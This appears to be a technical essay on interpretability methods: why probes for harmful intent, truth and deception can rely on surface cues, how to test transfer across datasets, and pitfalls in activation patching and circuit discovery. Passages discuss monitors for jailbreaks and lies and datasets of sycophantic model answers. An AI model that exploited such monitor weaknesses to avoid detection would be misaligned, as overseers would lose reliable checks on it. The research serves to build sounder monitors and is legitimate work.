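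A word classifier scored 84% to 100% on the original held-out examples. To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. Probes trained on the harmful originals still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also paraphrased them, the probes flagged at most about 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

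This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and trigger words. But the paraphrasing result might instead be due to GPT-4o's style, which a probe could classify as harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would test this. If the probes stopped flagging those too, the style would be responsible.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that linear probes for harmful intent worked almost perfectly on jailbreaks that weren't in their training data. A new jailbreak may change the text around a request more than the request itself, which would make this an easier test than switching to another dataset.

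### What a failed transfer leaves open

A probe can fail on new data even if the model represents the concept. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether requests were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of the original harmful requests correctly. The information was therefore probably available in the models, and the probes had relied on something else.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they broke the user's expectation.

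The second dataset changes the concept as well as the text. True statements count as lies in it, so a probe for literal truth should fail there. Probes trained on that dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on the ordinary truth datasets, as one would expect if they had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset fails to find it. That is plausible, but the probe had seen examples from every dataset they tested it on, so its scores have the same weakness as those from any held-out split. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors of malicious prompts more strictly, by leaving one whole dataset out of training at a time. It also compares each SAE feature's weight in classifiers trained with and without a given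 dataset. If the weight shrinks sharply or changes sign when the dataset is left out, the feature is probably a shortcut for that dataset.

Restricting which directions a probe can use can also improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had a language model judge which of the main directions of variation in the activations looked relevant to deception in general, then trained probes on those alone. On one deception dataset, this closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the test data, but on another it closed only 25%.

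### A procedure for the second dataset

1. Write down the prediction before running the test: which feature, which threshold, which datasets, and what score would count as failure. Garg recommends fixing the baseline in advance too. Otherwise, the best of many datasets and layers may look good by luck.
2. Match the two classes within each dataset on length, format and vocabulary. In the sycophancy data of Ying and colleagues, each pair has the same question and the same description of the user. Only the user's preferred answer and the model's reply differ.
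3. Include a dataset in which the suspected cue is absent or points the other way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does this for truth by separating it from how likely a statement is and from whether the model is following instructions. Some earlier lie detectors turned out to follow those properties.
4. Train a classifier on words alone, using the same training examples as the probe, and test it on every dataset without retraining. Add length and formatting as inputs, because word counts can miss them.
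5. Keep the feature and threshold fixed. Report accuracy at that threshold together with AUROC, which doesn't depend on it.
6. Report each dataset separately. Suppose 90% of dataset A and 10% of dataset B have the concept, the two are the same size, and a feature fires on everything in A and nothing in B. It is right 90% of the time on the pooled data, yet within either dataset it can't tell the classes apart.

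### Reading a transfer table

In this invented example, a researcher selects four features on dataset A and tests them on three others. Each test set has 500 examples, half of which contain the concept, so the scores are accurate to within about four percentage points.

| | A, held out | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, trained on A | 88% | 86% | 52% | 31% |
| Feature 1 | 85% | 84% | 51% | 34% |
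| Feature 2 | 84% | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| Feature 3 | 86% | 85% | 80% | 53% |
| Feature 4 | 85% | 82% | 55% | 54% |

Transfer to dataset B doesn't show that a feature tracks more than words, because the word classifier transfers to B as well. B probably shares A's source or format. If a paper reported results only on A and B, all four features would look equally good.

Feature 1's accuracy rises and falls with the word classifier's, including in D, where the cue is more common in the wrong class, so its label should describe the cue. Feature 2 keeps its accuracy when the cue disappears and when it reverses, as a feature that tracks the concept should. The next step would be to insert the cue words into unrelated text, as Ma and colleagues did, and check that Feature 2 does not activate.

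Feature 3 is harder to interpret. It works when the cue is absent but not when the cue is misleading, so it may respond to both the concept and the cue, with the two cancelling out in D. Alternatively, it may follow a narrower concept that D doesn't contain. Checking its errors in D would help distinguish these explanations, since under the first they should be concentrated in the examples where the cue is misleading. The feature's 73% average over the three new datasets hides the difference between C and D.

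Feature 4 appears to fail on C and D, but its AUROC might still be 0.90 on both. It would then rank the examples well, and only its threshold would be wrong, perhaps because it fires more weakly on shorter texts. The researcher could keep the label but would need to set a new threshold for each kind of text. If the AUROC were also near 0.5, the feature would have failed to transfer.

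## Matching prompts and tokens in causal experiments

A feature can remain accurate on every new dataset without affecting the model's output. Researchers often use activation patching to find which parts of a model matter for a behavior. They copy an activation from one run into another and measure how the output changes. The result depends on which prompts they compare and whether their tokens align by position.

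### How activation patching works

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

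Most patches only shift the probabilities. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, measures the shift as

$$R=\frac{M_p-M_c}{M_o-M_c}$$

Here $M$ is the log-probability of the original prompt's answer ("Paris") minus that of the other prompt's answer ("Rome"). The subscripts stand for the original run, the counterfactual run on the other prompt, and the patched run. $R$ is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

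Researchers test many components and the connections between them to look for a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce a behavior by itself. Many circuit studies use a task called indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

### When one name has an extra token

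Suppose a tokenizer keeps " Mary" whole but splits " Marietta" into " Mari" and "etta". With each name, the prompt then looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | When | ␣Mary | ␣and | ␣John | ␣went | ␣out | , | ␣John | ␣gave | ␣milk | ␣to | |
| Marietta | When | ␣Mari | etta | ␣and | ␣John | ␣went | ␣out | , | ␣John | ␣gave | ␣milk | ␣to |

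From position 3 onwards, the two prompts never have the same word at the same position. If a researcher copies the activation at position 8 from the Mary run into the Marietta run, the activation for the second "John" replaces the one for the comma, and the Marietta run's own activation for the second "John" stays unchanged. A component that detects the repeated name could then look unimportant. A patch at position 11 would overwrite the activation for "milk", although the model predicts the answer at position 12.

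Counting positions from the end of the prompt aligns all the tokens after the name. But GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so an activation copied from position 11 to position 12 still carries some information about the wrong position. The token "etta" also has no counterpart in the other prompt.

An error of one token position can roughly halve the measured effect. *What's in a Name?* (2026) patched activations in prompts about drugs. In the model Meditron3, the largest effect was 0.176 at the last token of the drug's name, 0.086 at the token before it and 0.004 at the first.

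### Scoring only the first token of the answer

The extra token also affects the score. Suppose the researcher aligns the final " to" correctly and copies its activation from the Marietta run into the Mary run. These probabilities are invented:

| | Marietta run | Mary run | Patched Mary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Mary" | 60% × 1/60 = 1% | 60% | 10% |
| " Mari" | 60% | 1% | 40% |
| "etta", given " Mari" | 90% | 3% | 3% |
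| "Marietta" in full | 54% | 0.03% | 1.2% |

In the Marietta run, " Mari" is 60 times as likely as " Mary", and in the Mary run the ratio is reversed. Measured on the first token, the patch restores 67% of the original preference and makes " Mari" four times as likely as " Mary". It restores only 47% when measured on the complete name, and Mary is still about eight times as likely as Marietta. The patch changed only the last position of the prompt, so when the model predicts "etta" from the next position, it has to attend to the name in the prompt, which is still "Mary".

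The error can also hide an effect. If the two candidates were "Marietta" and "Mariana" and both began with the token " Mari", the first token couldn't distinguish them.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* avoids the problem by scoring the whole answer $a$, which has $T$ tokens:

$$S(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid \text{prompt},\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Longer answers tend to have lower scores, but a fixed penalty for the extra token cancels out of $R$, which depends only on differences between runs. Each token is scored given the correct earlier tokens, so the formula doesn't test whether the model would have written those tokens itself. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes comparing the probabilities of whole sequences as an alternative, and notes that almost all work in the field uses tasks with single-token answers.

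Even with single-token answers, the choice of score can affect the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a subject's name looked more important when the score was probability than when it was logit difference.

### What the remedies cost

Makelov and colleagues used only names that are single tokens in GPT-2. This keeps token positions aligned across prompts and allows each answer to be scored as one token, but it excludes many rare and foreign names. The experiment also can't show how the model assembles a name from several tokens, which happens in the early layers.

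*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such restrictions reduce the number of usable words. Of Pythia's roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries, 26,863 are whole words in unaccented letters. After the researchers also required lowercase words and matched their lengths across four frequency bands, 2,812 remained. The rarest band had only 97 lowercase words, too few to include in the main comparison.

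Names that span several tokens can be used if both prompts have the same number of tokens. *What's in a Name?* compared each real drug name with three altered versions and kept only the sets in which the four names had equal token counts and so did the four prompts. A further filter for a measurable effect left 168 sets. Equal counts don't guarantee that the second token of one name plays the same role as the second token of another.

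Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, align prompts by dividing each one into spans that have the same roles across prompts. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, however many tokens each has. The method adds up a connection's scores within each span, then averages the totals over the prompts.

Grouping tokens into spans allows more varied prompts, but someone has to decide which spans correspond. Haklay and colleagues automated that step with a language model and got circuits about as faithful as those based on human-designed spans. Adding scores within a span can still hide effects of opposite sign, because they cancel. When the team let scores cancel across whole prompts, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% when they only changed the sample of prompts. The method also subtracts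 one run's activations from the other's at each position, so the two prompts in a pair still have to align token by token.

In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) call constructing suitable prompt pairs the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit research mostly on a few standard tasks. Of the six methods their software supports most fully, two need no second prompt. These two avoid misalignment between prompts, but they don't provide a comparison with a prompt that differs in one known respect.

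### How an average can hide opposite effects

An average over perfectly aligned prompts can still be misleading. Sentences in the name task come in either ABBA order, where the answer is the name mentioned first ("Mary and John … John gave … to Mary"), or BABA order, where it is mentioned second ("John and Mary … John gave … to Mary").

Suppose a patch raises the model's preference for the right name by 0.6 in ABBA prompts and lowers it by 1.2 in BABA prompts. If a share $p$ of the prompts are ABBA, the average effect is

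$$0.6\,p-1.2\,(1-p)=1.8\,p-1.2$$

| Share of ABBA prompts | Average effect | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.42 | The patch helps |
| 67% | 0 | The patch does nothing |
| 50% | −0.30 | The patch hurts |
| 20% | −0.84 | The patch hurts a lot |

The model is the same in every row, so only the mix of prompts changes the finding. Adding more prompts with the same mix doesn't correct this. If effects within each order have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1,000 prompts in the second row would give an average effect of zero with an uncertainty of ±0.06, even though the typical effect is far from zero in both orders.

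The informal post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In one, an SAE feature seemed important for the name task as a whole, but its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. In the other, adding a steering vector changed a model's answers smoothly on average, but a significant share of individual answers moved in the opposite direction.

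The post recommends reporting the variance beside the average. If a researcher already suspects a cause, it also helps to calculate how much of the variance that cause explains. In the second row of the table, word order explains 74%. Trying different splits until one fits would produce false discoveries.

The effect of a connection normally varies somewhat between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. If the effects were normally distributed, only about 2% would have the opposite sign from the average. With a common faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so under the same assumption at least 16% would have the opposite sign. Some apparent reversals may therefore come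 from the approximation, and exact patching on those prompts would show which ones.

### Circuits under other templates

If a circuit depends on the wording of the prompts, results from a single template may apply only to that template. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. In Pythia 160M, they grouped by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

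One attention head in GPT-2 copies the answer in both ABBA and BABA prompts but receives different information in each. In the BABA example, four earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair. That signal can't identify the answer in ABBA prompts, where the copying head uses more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

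*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a similar split in subject–verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Models trained to have mostly zero weights also used different circuits for different templates. Wu et al. argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are endless.

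But circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits differed, but each worked about as well on words from the other frequency bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did find a difference in small models the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. This is good evidence that overlap alone is a poor test of whether computations differ, but the study held templates fixed, so it doesn't settle the question for them.

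Other results vary with what the researchers changed. Several are reported as a Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

- **Paraphrases.** Méloux and colleagues report an average index of 0.80 between circuits found on paraphrased prompts and 0.56 between circuits found on resampled data. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the study didn't paraphrase the agreement task.
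- **Instructions.** *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as resampling the data did.
- **Contrast prompts.** *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts and replaced the ones it compared them with. On one task the index fell to 0.07, yet the resulting steering vectors stayed similar and had similar effects. For sycophancy, the method found nothing usable when the contrast prompts lacked the targets' multiple-choice format.

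A more informative test is to find a circuit on one template and run it on another. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) did this for subject–verb agreement. The circuit scored 83% on its original template and 81% to 88% on most altered versions, but it failed when an adverb came just before the verb. Some circuits therefore hold across templates, but claims about them should exclude the templates where they fail.

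A test of whether a circuit transfers should keep only the connections that belong to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common shortcut of keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With that shortcut, almost any circuit could appear to transfer.

No one appears to have repeated circuit discovery on the same prompts split into different tokens. The closest evidence comes from translated prompts, where Franco and colleagues found that a multilingual model reused components across four languages, but the signals between those components often differed. Translation changes the words and grammar as well as the tokens, so this comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

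### Patching a single direction

Makelov and colleagues describe an illusion that has nothing to do with tokens or the corpus. Their names were all single tokens, and they tested on new names, objects and templates. The illusion comes from the intervention itself, when researchers patch one direction within a component instead of the whole component. If $\mathbf h_A$ and $\mathbf h_B$ are the component's activations on two prompts and $\mathbf v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

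$$\mathbf h_B+(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h_A-\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h_B)\,\mathbf v$$

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third value plus twice the second, for a total of $x$. The first value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the output for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves the third value, which normally carries the signal, unchanged. The first value differs between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second from 0 to 2.

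They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
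|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't reach later layers, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, patching worked with the full direction, with only the part that reaches later layers, and with the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding one is weak evidence of what the layer learned.

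Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks spread information over many neurons and that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. A faithful direction can include some of that variation, so its dependence on that variation isn't a sign of error.

They support this with the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This counterexample depends on not rescaling the remaining direction, because the patch works fully again if that direction is rescaled to length 1. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the illusory direction, so the removal test can't distinguish the two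 directions in this toy network, with or without rescaling.

The reply also questions the evidence from real models. The MLP intervention with the 46.7% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is still important. Their second experiment, on factual recall, provides weaker evidence because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The training may only have found a direction that produces that one answer.

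Both sides expect such directions to be common in MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. Both also find the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8. The reply's own trained direction changed the answer in 70% of cases there, compared with 4% in the MLP. The two sides disagree about whether the MLP direction is a misleading artefact or a real fact about the network's geometry.

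A successful patch along a trained direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all later layers read, and checking the direction's role by other means. Patching the whole component is an easy first check. If it has no effect but patching one direction inside the component does, the researcher needs more evidence before claiming that the component carries the concept.
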